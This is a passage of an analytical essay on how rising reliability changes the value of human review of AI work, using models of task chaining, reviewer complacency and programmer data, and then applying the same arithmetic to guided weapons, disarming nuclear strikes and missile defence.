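In general, a review stops paying for itself when the failure rate falls below r/(cL), where r is the price of a review, c is the share of failures it catches, and L is the part of the loss that falls on the firm. Doubling r, or halving either c or L, lowers the break-even reliability from 99.375 to 98.75 percent. Raising L tenfold instead increases it from 99.375 to 99.9375 percent, one nine higher. In an economy whose jobs carry very different stakes, reviewers would therefore disappear gradually as reliability improved by several nines.

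### Checking only the doubtful cases

A firm can also review only some jobs. Suppose the machine in the example is 99.375 percent reliable on average, but most of its failures fall in an identifiable tenth of jobs, where it fails 5 percent of the time, compared with 0.14 percent on the rest. Reviewing only the risky tenth lowers the average cost to $3.75, about half the cost of reviewing everything or nothing. The firm then needs only a tenth as many reviewers, and it can start reducing their number well before average reliability reaches the break-even point.

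*Operating Imperfect AI* (Wang and Rachev, 2026) presents a mathematical model of this kind of triage for services such as fraud detection and radiology. Software gives every case a risk score, and cases above a cutoff go to a fixed team of experts. Each review uses paid expert time and also delays all the cases behind it. In the model, the best policy is to raise the cutoff as the queue grows, accepting more errors to limit delays.

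The policy also lowers the cutoff when the machine becomes less reliable, as may happen when its cases start to differ from those it learned on. The experts are then busiest when the machine is least reliable, and beyond a certain combination of workload and unreliability, no policy can keep errors down without letting the queue grow indefinitely. A firm that has dismissed its reviewers can't respond this way. If the machine in the example slipped from 99.5 to 97 percent, the cost of a job without review would rise from $6 to $31. With reviewers still on staff, it would be $12. This is a reason to keep some reviewers after they stop paying for themselves, and it also makes the drop in their number less abrupt.

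### O-rings and bundled automation

Michael Kremer published an economic model of fragile chains in 1993, long before AI agents. He named it after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. In his model, making something takes many tasks, and its value depends on the quality of every task multiplied together, as in the formula for a chain. *The O‐ring theory of the firm* defines an O-ring process more generally, as one in which the chance of a defect eventually rises towards certainty as the number of workers grows. Extra workers may lower the chance that any one of them makes a mistake, but they also add stages at which something can go wrong.

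Making one task more reliable is worth most when the other tasks are already reliable. Suppose a product works only if ten tasks all succeed. Raising one task's success rate from 90 to 99.9 percent adds 3.8 percentage points to the product's chance of success if the other nine each succeed 90 percent of the time, and 9.8 points if they each succeed 99.9 percent of the time.

Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, add a worker with a fixed amount of time. When a machine takes over one task, the worker spends the freed time on the remaining tasks and does them better. Suppose a worker splits an hour evenly between two tasks, each task's quality equals the share of the hour spent on it, and the product's quality is the two multiplied together. Without a machine, that is 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. If a machine does one task with quality m, the worker can spend the whole hour on the other,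 and the product's quality is m. The machine is therefore worth using once m exceeds 0.25, even though the worker did the same task at 0.5. At m = 0.25, the product is as good as before, with the machine doing one of the two tasks.

Gans and Goldfarb conclude that automating one task changes the return to automating others, so decisions about automation come in discrete steps and can involve several tasks at once, even when the machine improves smoothly. They also find that workers' income can rise while automation is partial, because the remaining human tasks are the bottleneck and become more valuable. They argue that common indices of jobs' exposure to AI, which add up the risk to each task separately, overstate how many workers AI will displace when tasks depend on one another.

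Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, studies where firms draw the boundaries between jobs. Smooth technical change shifts the content of jobs to first order, but the saving from adjusting the boundaries is only second order, because moving a boundary near the cheapest arrangement barely changes the firm's costs. Jobs can therefore change noticeably for almost no gain. The reviewers in the first example are an extreme case, since their jobs disappear while the firm saves only six cents. Discrete reorganisation occurs when the number of jobs changes or when firms adopt standard interfaces between them.

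Learning can also delay the gains. *Workflows and Automation* considers clusters of tasks in which doing one task makes a worker better at the others. Automating the first few tasks in a cluster adds little or no output, because workers keep doing some of them by hand to stay good at the rest. Automating the rest adds more, because workers no longer need the practice.

### Longer runs between checks

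In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) add the reviewer to a model of this kind. A firm must complete a fixed sequence of steps. A worker can do a step by hand, or ask an AI system to do it and check the result, repeating the request until the result is right. If one request and check take time t and the AI succeeds with probability q, the step takes t/q on average. The worker can also let the AI carry out several steps in a row and check only the last output. If t is now the time for one request and the final check, the run takes an average of t divided by the product of the steps' success probabilities. Adding a step to the run adds no checking to each attempt, but it makes each attempt more likely to fail.

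In one of their examples, a job has three steps.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time by hand | 25 | 6 | 8 |
| Time for one AI request and check | 25 | 3.5 | 4 |
| AI's chance of success | 95% | 30% | 90% |

If each step is assigned separately, the first two cost less by hand and the third costs less with AI, for a total of 35.4 units. If the AI runs all three and the worker checks only the final result, an attempt succeeds about 26 percent of the time. The job then takes about four attempts at 4 units each, for a total of 15.6 units. The AI does the second step in this arrangement, even though it usually fails at that step and a person could do it for less. Giving the step to a person would split up the AI's run, and someone would then have to spend about 25 units on the first step.

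This result holds only if the final check catches every failure and attempts fail independently. If the AI fails the second step every time in seven jobs out of ten, as GPT-5 did on some of METR's tasks, the worker will eventually have to do that step by hand in those jobs.

A second example shows what happens as AI improves. Demirer and colleagues measure the AI's general quality by a number α between 0 and 1, and set its chance of success on a step of difficulty d at α^d. A job has one hard step of difficulty 11 and one easy step of difficulty 1, with the same times as steps 2 and 3 above.

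| AI quality (α) | Cheapest arrangement | Total time over this range |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.50 | Both steps by hand | 14 throughout |
| 0.50 to 0.92 | AI does the easy step, worker checks it | Falls from 14 to 10.3 |
| Above 0.92 | AI does both steps, worker checks the end | Falls from 10.3 to 4 |

Below α = 0.50, improvements save no time. Just before the second threshold, raising α by 0.01 saves 0.05 units of time, and just after it the same improvement saves about 1.25. Total time doesn't jump at either threshold, but the rate at which it falls changes, very sharply at the second. Someone who judged the AI just before the second threshold by what the last few improvements had saved would therefore badly underestimate the next few. Demirer and colleagues compare this pattern to steam, electricity and computers, which delivered modest gains at first and had their full effect only after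 firms had reorganised production around them.

The order of the steps also matters. In a third example, two steps that suit AI alternate with two that don't, and the firm does everything by hand in 28 units of time. If the two suitable steps are adjacent, the firm can run them together with a single check, and the total falls to 24.2. Two jobs with the same share of work that suits AI can therefore reach their thresholds at different times.

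The thresholds are sharp only when there are few steps. Suppose instead that a very long task consists of identical steps, and that a failed attempt wastes only the time spent checking it. Checking time per step is then lowest with one check about every 1/f steps, where f is the failure rate of a step. That is a check every 10 steps at 90 percent reliability, every 100 at 99 percent and every 1,000 at 99.9 percent. Each extra nine cuts checking time about tenfold, and the decline is nearly smooth. Because a person always verifies the end of every run in the model, it can explain why people would check less and less often but not why they would stop.

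Demirer and colleagues compared the model with data on what people already use AI for. They took the tasks of more than 850 occupations from O*NET, a database of work in the United States, and used records of conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude to identify which ones AI performs. O*NET does not list tasks in the order people do them, so they used a language model to order them. They also used 525 groups of business activities whose order practitioners had written down.

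In both datasets, AI-performed tasks were next to each other more often than they would be by chance. The runs were short, averaging 1.45 tasks in the occupations and 1.16 in the business processes. AI was 11 percentage points more likely to do a task if it also did the one next to it, but this difference fell to 4 to 6 points when the researchers compared similar occupations or similar tasks. In the business processes, AI did less of the work where the steps suited to AI were scattered. There was no clear effect in the occupations, perhaps because the language model's ordering of the tasks was too rough.

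Demirer and colleagues stress that these are correlations. The data fit the idea that AI work comes in runs, but they leave the two most important predictions untested, that there is a threshold and that people stop checking the work within a run. Detecting a threshold would take data on how firms reorganised as AI improved. Showing that people had stopped checking would take records of who reviewed what, and the researchers counted both automated and assisted tasks as performed by AI.

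### A production line with fifty stations

Fang, Tao and Li (2026), all affiliated with a robotics company, apply the chain formula to factory staffing in *Capability Thresholds and Manufacturing Topology*. Their production line has 50 robot stations, and a failure at any of them interrupts the line. At 99 percent reliability per station, a failure occurs about every two cycles, so someone has to watch the line almost continuously. At 99.9 percent, a failure occurs every 20 cycles, and occasional supervision is enough. At 99.99 percent, a failure occurs every 200 cycles, which they consider rare enough for staff to handle remotely. They argue that factories could then move away from places with many available workers, and they describe the change as a phase transition.

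This model has no factory data behind it, and the change appears more gradual when worked out from its own numbers. If a cycle lasts one minute and a technician takes two minutes to clear a failure, each line occupies one technician at 99 percent reliability, a tenth of one at 99.9 percent and a hundredth at 99.99 percent. A company with a hundred lines in one place would need about 100 technicians, then 10, then one. A plant with a single line can't employ a tenth of a person, so unless it shares a technician with other plants, it has to keep one on site until it needs nobody, and its staff does jump from one to zero.

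### Reviewers who stop looking

The $5 reviewer catches 80 percent of failures, no matter how rare they are. Real people adjust how closely they check based on what they expect to find, and they don't always adjust well. In a 2007 review of experiments, Wickens and Dixon found that people performed worse with diagnostic aids such as alarms than without them when the aids were less than about 70 percent reliable. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* puts the threshold at around 75 percent and describes how people may keep relying on an aid below it, even when they would do better to ignore it.

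An alarm that guesses between two possibilities is right half the time, so an aid at 70 percent carries some information. It does harm because people who are busy with another task trust it too much. The figure is a break-even reliability for advice to a person who remains in charge, and it is of little use for judging when a machine can work alone. People can also trust an aid too little. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* reports that people with an aid more reliable than they are do better than they would alone, but worse than if they always followed the aid. Review is worth less when the reviewer sometimes overrules correct output. If the reviewer in the example spoiled one good job in a thousand, at $1,000 each, review would stop paying for itself at 99.25 percent reliability.

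The usual danger with very reliable machines is complacency. Operators who have seen a machine work for a long time without trouble monitor it less, and may miss its first failure. Suppose the reviewer's catch rate falls from 80 to 40 percent as the machine improves from 97 to 99 percent. Six failures per 1,000 jobs get past the reviewer both before and after the improvement, so customers gain nothing even though the machine's failure rate has fallen by two thirds. Each job now costs $12 with review and $11 without it, but the firm may keep paying for review without noticing the loss. Such a firm gradually loses much of its oversight before anyone decides to end it.

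*Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong, 2026) shows how a more reliable tool could lower output. In its model, a worker decides how much effort to make before finding out whether the AI tool has worked. Suppose success is worth 1 to the worker, full effort guarantees success but reduces the worker's payoff by 0.1, and the tool can do the whole job with probability q. Full effort then leaves the worker with 0.9, while relying on the tool gives q on average. The worker therefore makes the effort, and every job succeeds, until the tool's reliability passes 90 percent. At that point the worker stops trying, and the success rate drops from 100 to about 90 percent.

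Output drops abruptly at the threshold, but the worker is equally well off on either side, as is the firm that drops its reviewers. The loss falls on anyone who relies on the work. As the tool improves further, output recovers, reaching 99.9 percent of its old level when the tool is 99.9 percent reliable. This result comes from a deliberately simple special case with no data, and it depends on the worker being unable to inspect the tool's output before deciding how hard to work. Aouad and colleagues also cite a related model in which an employer may prefer a less reliable tool because a more reliable one is harder and more expensive to monitor.

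### Two studies of programmers

Programming is a good place to study when human checking ends, because programmers adopted AI early and their tools record who reviewed what. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) merged per engineer. By April 2026 the average developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025, and the company labelled about 90 percent of them as written by AI.

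| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests that an AI tool reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |

The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly. On this measure, the company doubled its output and cut back human review without a visible loss of quality. He and colleagues caution that counting reversals misses many defects, outages and maintenance problems, and they claim only to have found no sudden drop in quality. They estimate that AI multiplied output by between 1.5 and 2.09. They also consider the company close to a best case, since it had many new projects and no limit on spending for AI tools.

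The share of changes that people reviewed at this company fell by 21 percentage points over many months. The total number of changes more than tripled, so people were still reviewing roughly 2.4 times as many as before, while the pool of reviewers grew by half. The company reduced the share because reviewers ran short, which made their time more valuable, and because AI tools took over part of the work, not because measured reliability had passed a break-even point. An AI reviewer may miss the same kinds of errors as the AI that wrote the code, so it is unclear how much of the lost human checking these tools replaced.

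Other evidence is mixed on how much work AI-written code makes for reviewers. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people needed 11.8 percent more rounds of review for AI-written code than for human-written code. It also cites a study in which many AI-written pull requests received no review. He et al. found no extra rounds at their company, although AI-written changes took about 20 percent longer to go from first human review to approval.

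In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) looked at how much of the extra code reaches users. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for sharing and managing code, and compared each developer who adopted AI tools with a similarly active one from a year earlier. Adopting all three generations of tools, from automatic completion to agents that work alone, raised the number of commits (saved changes to code) by 180 percent, projects worked on by 50 percent, and finished releases by 30 percent.

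They attribute the gap to people still having to review the code and prepare the releases. They estimate that AI's output is a very poor substitute for human effort at the next stage, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. In a simple model with that elasticity and the two inputs weighted equally, even an unlimited supply of code would raise output by only 26 percent if human effort stayed the same.

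If this explanation is right, it gives the threshold argument some support. Commits grew to 2.8 times their old level and releases to only 1.3 times, so removing every human bottleneck in between might roughly double releases from their current level. But neither study measured how reliable the AI tools were, so neither shows how many nines of reliability that would take. Demirer, Musolff and Yang also found a limit beyond the reviewers. New apps have become more common on three of the four large marketplaces they examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen on any of them. Either the additional apps are poor or users take time to find them, and the data don't show which.

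## Precision weapons, disarming strikes and missile defence

An attacker whose bomb misses can only send another, unlike a software company, which can undo a faulty change after releasing it. The value of a more reliable weapon therefore depends on how much extra shots cost and whether the attacker must destroy every target or only most of them.

### Accuracy and the number of shots

Weapons engineers usually distinguish accuracy from reliability, which they define as the chance that a weapon launches, flies and detonates. A commander cares about the product of the two, which is the chance that one shot destroys its target.

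The measured reliability of precision weapons also depends on the unit of work counted. After the 1991 Gulf War, the US Defense Department reported that 80 percent of the bombs from its F-117 stealth aircraft had hit. *Operation Desert Storm* (1997), an audit by the US General Accounting Office (GAO), found that F-117s released bombs on only 75 percent of scheduled strikes, which lowers the hit rate per scheduled strike to 60 percent. About a third of the reported hits also lacked support or conflicted with other records, and excluding them lowers the rate to about 40 percent. GAO put the true figure between 41 and 60 percent. The department's 98 percent success rate for Tomahawk cruise missiles measured only whether they launched successfully.

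The standard measure of accuracy is the circular error probable (CEP), the radius of the circle around the aim point within which half the shots land. If misses scatter evenly in all directions and follow a bell curve, a weapon that functions properly succeeds with probability 1 − 0.5^((R/CEP)²), where R is the lethal radius, the distance within which the weapon destroys its target.

If n shots are independent, they all miss with probability 0.5^(n(R/CEP)²). Setting this to 10 percent gives the number of shots needed for a 90 percent chance of at least one hit, n = 3.32 (CEP/R)².

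| CEP divided by lethal radius | Chance that one shot succeeds | Shots for a 90 percent chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.7% | 332 |
| 5 | 2.7% | 83 |
| 2 | 16% | 13 |
| 1 | 50% | 3.3 |
| 0.55 | 90% | 1 |
| 0.32 | 99.9% | 1 |

Nearly all the saving in rounds comes from raising reliability to 90 percent. Raising it further, to 99.9 percent, saves only about a tenth of a round per target if the commander can see the result and fire again, but two rounds per target if the commander has to fire blind and wants to be 99.9 percent sure of success.

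The last two rows of the table differ little. Better guidance that cuts CEP by only 42 percent raises a working missile's chance of destroying its target from 90 to 99.9 percent. Mechanical reliability then becomes the limit, because a missile that fails to fly one time in ten destroys only 90 percent of its targets even with perfect aim.

### From two thousand bombs to two or three

A common comparison is the number of 2,000-pound bombs needed to hit a target of 6,000 square feet. In the Second World War it took about 9,000 bombs and 1,500 flights by B-17 bombers. In Vietnam it took 176 bombs and 44 flights, and in the Gulf War 30 unguided bombs and eight flights, or a single laser-guided bomb. The number of bombs needed rises with the square of the circular error probable (CEP), the radius within which half the bombs land, so accuracy had to improve only about sevenfold to cut the number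 51-fold between the Second World War and Vietnam.

A laser-guided bomb steers towards a spot of laser light that an aircraft shines on the target. *Six Decades of Guided Munitions and Battle Networks* (Watts, 2007) reports that American pilots dive-bombing heavily defended targets in North Vietnam between 1965 and 1968 had a CEP of 500 feet. A 2,000-pound bomb has a lethal radius of 15 to 20 feet against most targets, so even at 20 feet the formula gives about 2,075 bombs for a 90 percent chance. Watts also reports that the Air Force dropped 1,601 laser-guided bombs of that size in 1969 and 61 percent scored direct hits, a rate at which two or three bombs are enough. Watts cites a lower estimate as well, a 100-fold gain in accuracy and effectiveness over unguided bombs in the 1972 campaign. The 500-foot figure comes from pilots under heavy fire, so the formula probably overstates the usual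 gain.

The best-known example is the Thanh Hoa bridge, which carried most of the supplies moving south from Hanoi. American aircraft flew about 870 sorties against it in three years and lost eleven planes, but the bridge was still standing when the bombing stopped in 1968. On 13 May 1972, 14 aircraft attacked with 24 laser-guided bombs and 48 smaller unguided ones, and knocked one span off its support. Trains could not cross for the rest of the year, but the North Vietnamese soon had trucks crossing again, and the Americans had to return several times. The two campaigns also differed in more than accuracy, since some of the guided missiles that failed in the 1960s carried warheads too small to bring down a bridge.

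Accuracy also let commanders attack targets they had previously left alone. In June 1972, laser-guided bombs destroyed the three generators of the Lang Chi power station without breaching the dam they stood on. No number of unguided bombs could have done this, because the misses would have hit the dam. A miss would have done much more harm there than at Thanh Hoa, so the bombs had to be more reliable for the strike to be worth making.

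The US Air Force still took almost 20 years to make guided bombs central to its plans. Watts attributes much of the delay to culture, since fighter pilots earned their standing by their skill at dive-bombing. The general who had used the bombs so successfully in Vietnam also doubted that they would work under the clouds of central Europe, because lasers need clear air. Many officers believed that the F-16 fighter's bombing computer made unguided bombs nearly as effective for much less money.

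On a practice range, unguided bombs are a much cheaper way to destroy a target than laser-guided bombs when dropped from low altitude, but not from high altitude. Watts calculates that a typical error in the F-16's aim produces a miss of about 25 feet when the pilot releases the bomb from 3,500 feet, and 127 feet from 18,000 feet. If half the bombs land within these distances of the target, and a bomb must land within 20 feet to destroy it, a 90 percent chance of destroying the target takes about five bombs from the lower altitude and 134 from the higher one. GAO gives the average price of an unguided bomb as $649 and of a laser-guided bomb as more than $30,000. Five unguided bombs therefore cost about $3,200, and 134 cost about $87,000. At a 60 percent hit rate, the same chance takes two or three laser-guided bombs, which cost about $75,000.

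Leaving out the cost of aircraft and crews, the guided bomb was poor value for an aircraft that could safely fly low, and cost about the same as unguided bombs for one that could not. In the Gulf War, anti-aircraft guns and small missiles kept most pilots at high altitude. Dropping 134 unguided bombs at four per flight would also take more than 30 flights over the target. Unguided bombs are better value against larger targets. For the 6,000-square-foot target, the formula gives 28 unguided bombs from 18,000 feet, costing $18,000 in total, which is close to the 30 bombs in the comparison above. In a small sample of Gulf War bridges, GAO found that destroying one took substantially more unguided than guided bombs, but the guided bombs cost substantially more in total.

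Guided munitions made up only 8 percent of the munitions used in the 1991 air campaign but 84 percent of their cost. The maker of the most advanced laser-guided bomb advertised "one target, one bomb." GAO checked 20 targets and found that each had received at least two bombs, with an average of four. That average is about what the hit rates above imply, since four bombs with a 41 to 60 percent chance of hitting give an 88 to 97 percent chance of at least one hit. Commanders often had to order the extra bombs without knowing whether they were needed, because damage reports came late or never. Intelligence staff assessed the damage at only 357 of 862 strategic targets.

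The Air & Space Forces Magazine editorial *GAO Launches a Dud* attacked an earlier summary of these findings for suggesting that guided weapons and stealthy aircraft had performed no better than older and cheaper systems. GAO did accept that small targets took clearly fewer guided bombs than unguided ones. By 2003, the United States normally fought its campaigns mostly with guided weapons.

At any given level of reliability, a guided weapon is worth most where the unguided alternative is nearly useless, so some parts of the armed forces had more reason to adopt guided weapons than others. American submariners adopted homing torpedoes in the 1940s because an unguided torpedo had almost no chance of hitting a submerged submarine that could turn and dive. Tank crews still relied on guns when Watts was writing, because a modern tank gun already hits with its first round at up to three or four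 kilometres.

### What the defender gets wrong

Biddle (1996), in *Victory Misunderstood*, argued that technology kept American losses in the Gulf War so low only in combination with skilled attackers and Iraqi mistakes. Many analysts had credited the new weapons with a revolution in warfare. His main evidence is the tank battle of 73 Easting, where an American cavalry regiment destroyed 113 Iraqi armoured vehicles and lost one to enemy fire. The Americans hit with 85 percent of their shots. But the Iraqis had parked their tanks behind loose piles of sand, which were visible from thousands of metres away and did not stop a tank round, and their forward posts had sent no warning of the attack.

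Analysts rebuilt the battle in a computer simulation and changed one condition at a time.

| Simulated battle | American vehicles lost |
|---|---|
| As it happened | 2 |
| Iraqis receive a warning but stay behind sand piles | About 2 |
| Iraqis dig in properly but receive no warning | 5 |
| Iraqis dig in and receive a warning | Almost 50 |
| Iraqis make both mistakes, but the Americans arrive strung out | More than 25 |
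| Iraqis make both mistakes, but the Americans lack thermal sights and control of the air | 40 |

The Americans have the same weapons in the first four rows, yet their losses range from two vehicles to more than 70 percent of the force. Correcting only one of the two Iraqi mistakes hardly helps the Iraqis, because the Americans can exploit the other, but correcting both greatly increases American losses. The defence depends on several steps, and the attacker's technology determines how many of them have to go right.

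This is a simulation of one battle in open desert, but Biddle has other evidence for the same conclusion. US Marines with 1960s tanks had no heavier losses than the Army did with its newest ones, and at the Army's training centre, a skilled opposing force with simulated Soviet tanks nearly always beat American units with the newest tanks. Biddle concludes that better weapons widen the gap between skilled and unskilled armies but make much less difference between two skilled ones. An estimate of what a more accurate weapon will achieve therefore needs an assumption about who it will be used against.

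### A hit rate that fell from 50 to 10 percent

Skilled opponents also attack the weapon's reliability directly. Excalibur is an American artillery shell guided by GPS. In Arizona in 2014, it functioned correctly 97 percent of the time, with a median miss of two metres, according to *Excalibur Increment 1b M982E1* (2014), a report by DOT&E, the Pentagon's testing office. It met its ten-metre accuracy requirement with or without GPS jamming. Earlier versions had been 87 percent reliable in Iraq and Afghanistan, where opponents lacked Russia's jamming equipment, according to DOT&E's *Excalibur*.

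Russian jamming cut the hit rate of Excalibur shells in Ukraine from more than half in early 2023 to less than one in ten within months, according to confidential Ukrainian assessments obtained by The Washington Post. The assessments also record that crews fired far fewer shells in the later period and that observers missed many of the impacts, so the exact rate is uncertain. If the figures are right, the number of shells needed for a 90 percent chance of a hit rose from about three to 22, assuming that each shell hits or misses independently. But a jammer affects every shell that passes through the cone of sky it covers, so the misses are not independent, and firing more shells at the same target may achieve little.

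The Joint Direct Attack Munition (JDAM) is a kit that turns an ordinary bomb into a GPS-guided one. After the Gulf War, American forces wanted a precise weapon for bad weather, according to RUSI's *Jamming JDAM*. Unlike laser guidance, satellite guidance doesn't need clear air, but it depends on a signal that an enemy can jam. Ukraine received the kits in February 2023, and within weeks bombs were missing by between 65 feet and three-quarters of a mile. The manufacturer supplied an improved version in May. The Russians stepped up their jamming, and the hit rate reached its lowest point in July, though it was above 60 percent for much of the year.

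Some weapons held up better. Nearly 90 percent of the smaller GBU-39 bombs hit their targets, and Ukrainian officers considered the Storm Shadow cruise missile harder to jam because it has two means of navigation besides GPS. Ukraine also asked for old unguided rockets that scatter bomblets over a wide area. Their large lethal radius makes up for their large CEP in the formula. Ukrainian officials told The Post that they expected the weapons then working well to become much less effective within a year.

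In war, the opponent chooses some of the conditions in which a weapon has to work, and can undo in a few months a nine of reliability that took years to engineer. An attacker with a temporary advantage has a reason to use it before the other side adapts.

Cheap drones can make up for low reliability with numbers. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds, analysts at RUSI, a British defence institute, estimated in early 2025 that 60 to 80 percent of Ukraine's small piloted attack drones failed to reach their targets, but that drones of this general class still accounted for 60 to 70 percent of damaged and destroyed Russian equipment. At those failure rates, an attacker needs five to ten drones for a 90 percent chance that at least one arrives, and may need more to destroy a tank, since many drones that reach a tank do not disable it. But each drone costs far less than a guided shell, and the pilot can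 usually see through its camera whether the previous drone hit.

If each drone costs $500 and succeeds 20 percent of the time, destroying a target costs $2,500 on average. A drone that succeeded 90 percent of the time would be worth up to $2,250, and one that succeeded 99.9 percent of the time would be worth up to about $2,500. Raising reliability from 20 to 90 percent is therefore worth $1,750 per drone, while raising it from 90 to 99.9 percent is worth about $250. The supply of drones and pilots is more likely to limit such attacks than the reliability of any one drone.

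### Destroying every missile

Drones suit targets that an army can wear down gradually. A disarming strike, by contrast, aims to destroy all of an opponent's nuclear weapons before they can be launched, and is the clearest case of an all-or-nothing objective. If a strike destroys 98 of 100 missiles, the remaining two may be enough to destroy two cities.

| Chance of destroying each target | Chance of destroying all 100 | Average number left |
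|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% | 10 |
| 99% | 37% | 1 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 0.1 |

In theory, raising each weapon's reliability from 90 to 99.9 percent takes an attacker from almost certain failure to about a 90 percent chance of destroying all 100 targets. An attacker with enough weapons can get the same chance by sending three 90 percent weapons against each target, provided their failures are independent. The more reliable weapon saves 200 warheads, which matters a great deal to a country with 150 and much less to one with thousands.

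Shared causes of failure remove much of the benefit of aiming several weapons at each target. If one failure in ten comes from something that makes every weapon aimed at a target fail, such as a wrong location on the map, the chance of destroying all 100 targets with three weapons each drops to about 34 percent.

Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argue that disarming strikes have become much more feasible. In the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, a 2017 summary of their research, they estimate that an American submarine-launched warhead's chance of destroying a hardened missile silo rose from about 9 percent in 1985 to about 90 percent in 2017. If accuracy accounts for the whole increase, the formula implies that the CEP shrank about fivefold.

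To have a 99.9 percent chance of destroying each of 200 silos, taken here as a large arsenal, an attacker would need 14,800 warheads at the old success rate per warhead (74 per silo) and 600 at the new one (three per silo). The first attack would have been infeasible, but a large nuclear power could carry out the second. Even then, it would have only an 82 percent chance of destroying every silo. Although the improvement was large, it took three decades, so rivals had time to notice it and respond.

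Lieber and Press add in *The New Era of Nuclear Weapons* that the accuracy depends on widely available technologies within reach of other nuclear states, including Russia, China and Pakistan. They also warn that cutting arsenals could make them more vulnerable. For example, an attacker with a 99 percent chance of destroying each silo has a 13 percent chance of destroying all of them if there are 200, but an 82 percent chance if there are 20. Cutting the number of silos tenfold helps the attacker as much as raising the chance per silo from 99 to 99.9 percent.

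Older work on the same calculation explains why a leader might not trust it. In 1976, John Steinbruner and Thomas Garwin argued that estimates of an attack on American silos depended on conditions no attacker could check in advance, such as whether the first explosions would destroy the warheads arriving behind them. In 1983, Matthew Bunn and Kosta Tsipis made a related argument about guidance. CEP measures how widely shots scatter around their average point of impact, but that point may not be the target. Slight errors in data on gravity or the atmosphere along a flight path could make all the missiles miss in the same direction, and no country has fired a large salvo over the routes it would use in a war.

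A shift in the missiles' average point of impact can ruin a disarming strike. A missile accurate enough to destroy 99.9 percent of its targets would destroy only about 45 percent if its average point of impact moved by one lethal radius. Firing three at each silo would still leave about one silo in six standing, and the attacker would find this out only afterwards. Modern navigation has probably made large shifts less likely than they were in 1983, but an attacker cannot fully rehearse such a strike. Even a 10 percent chance of an unforeseen fault that affects the whole force limits the chance of success to 90 percent, however reliable the individual missiles are.

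The defender can also reduce a strike's chance of success. Lieber and Press list three ways to protect an arsenal: hardening, concealment and redundancy, meaning more weapons of more kinds. Hardening a silo enough to halve the warhead's lethal radius cuts the chance of destroying it from 90 percent to 44 percent. Moving the missiles is cheaper and may work better, because accuracy is useless against a launcher that the attacker can't find. GAO found no confirmed kills from the effort to destroy Iraq's mobile Scud launchers in 1991, and the coalition had identified less than 15 percent of Iraq's nuclear-related facilities by the end of the air campaign.

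Suppose a country with 200 silos adds ten mobile launchers, and an attacker has a 99.9 percent chance of destroying each silo and a 90 percent chance of finding and destroying each launcher. Adding the launchers reduces the attacker's chance of destroying everything from 82 to 29 percent. Raising the success rate against silos to 99.99 percent increases that chance only to 34 percent. Progress in finding launchers would therefore be worth much more than progress in hitting silos. Lieber and Press argue that satellites, drones and faster data processing are making mobile launchers easier to find, though they still describe finding mobile forces as a major challenge.

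Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, write that mobile missiles and submarines survive largely because they are hard to track. They think machine learning could make tracking easier, though a disarming strike would need the locations in real time. They are more worried about how threatened states might react. A country that fears losing its ability to retaliate may accept riskier automation, such as automatic launch procedures or nuclear-armed drones. If the other side believes an improvement has made a disarming strike feasible, the danger of an accidental war could rise even if that belief is wrong.

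### Stopping every warhead

In missile defence, the defender rather than the attacker has to succeed every time. Watts notes that attackers with guided weapons need to get only one or two rounds through, and have seldom found it hard to fire enough at once to do so.

The United States protects its territory with Ground-based Midcourse Defense, which has 44 interceptors in Alaska and California meant to hit warheads in space. They succeeded in ten of 18 tests between 1999 and 2017, or 56 percent, and again in tests in 2019 and 2023. If the defender fires four interceptors at each warhead, each with a 56 percent chance of hitting, and their failures are independent, it stops a given warhead 96 percent of the time. With 40 interceptors, it stops all of ten warheads 68 percent of the time. Raising each interceptor's chance of hitting to 80 percent would increase this to 98 percent, or let the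 defender do about as well as before with 20 interceptors instead of 40.

Eighteen tests are too few to show how well the system would perform. Ten hits in 18 are consistent with a true hit rate anywhere from about 34 to 75 percent, which puts the chance of stopping all ten warheads between 12 and 96 percent. The range is so wide because, at these hit rates, the chance of stopping every warhead rises steeply with the reliability of each interceptor.

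The weakest assumption is again that interceptors fail independently. Interceptors of the same design may share a fault, and a decoy that fools one is likely to fool the next. If each warhead has a one in ten chance of being mistaken for a decoy, the chance of stopping all ten warheads falls from 68 to 24 percent. Perfect interceptors would raise that only to 35 percent, so money would be better spent on sensors than on more reliable interceptors.

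Attackers can respond by adding warheads. With 20 warheads and the same 40 interceptors, the defender has two interceptors per warhead, and the chance of stopping them all drops from 68 percent to about 1 percent. Doubling the interceptors to 80 raises the chance only to 47 percent, because the defender must stop twice as many warheads as before.

A missile defence depends less on near-perfect reliability when the incoming missiles carry ordinary explosives. Stopping 90 of 100 such missiles prevents roughly 90 percent of the damage, and moving to 99.9 percent prevents most of the rest. Because value rises roughly in proportion to the share of missiles stopped, a defence with a mediocre record can be well worth having. An imperfect defence may have some value even against nuclear weapons, since it can save cities and make an attacker less sure of the result. It can also help a country that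 strikes first, because the defence then faces only the few enemy missiles that survived its strike.

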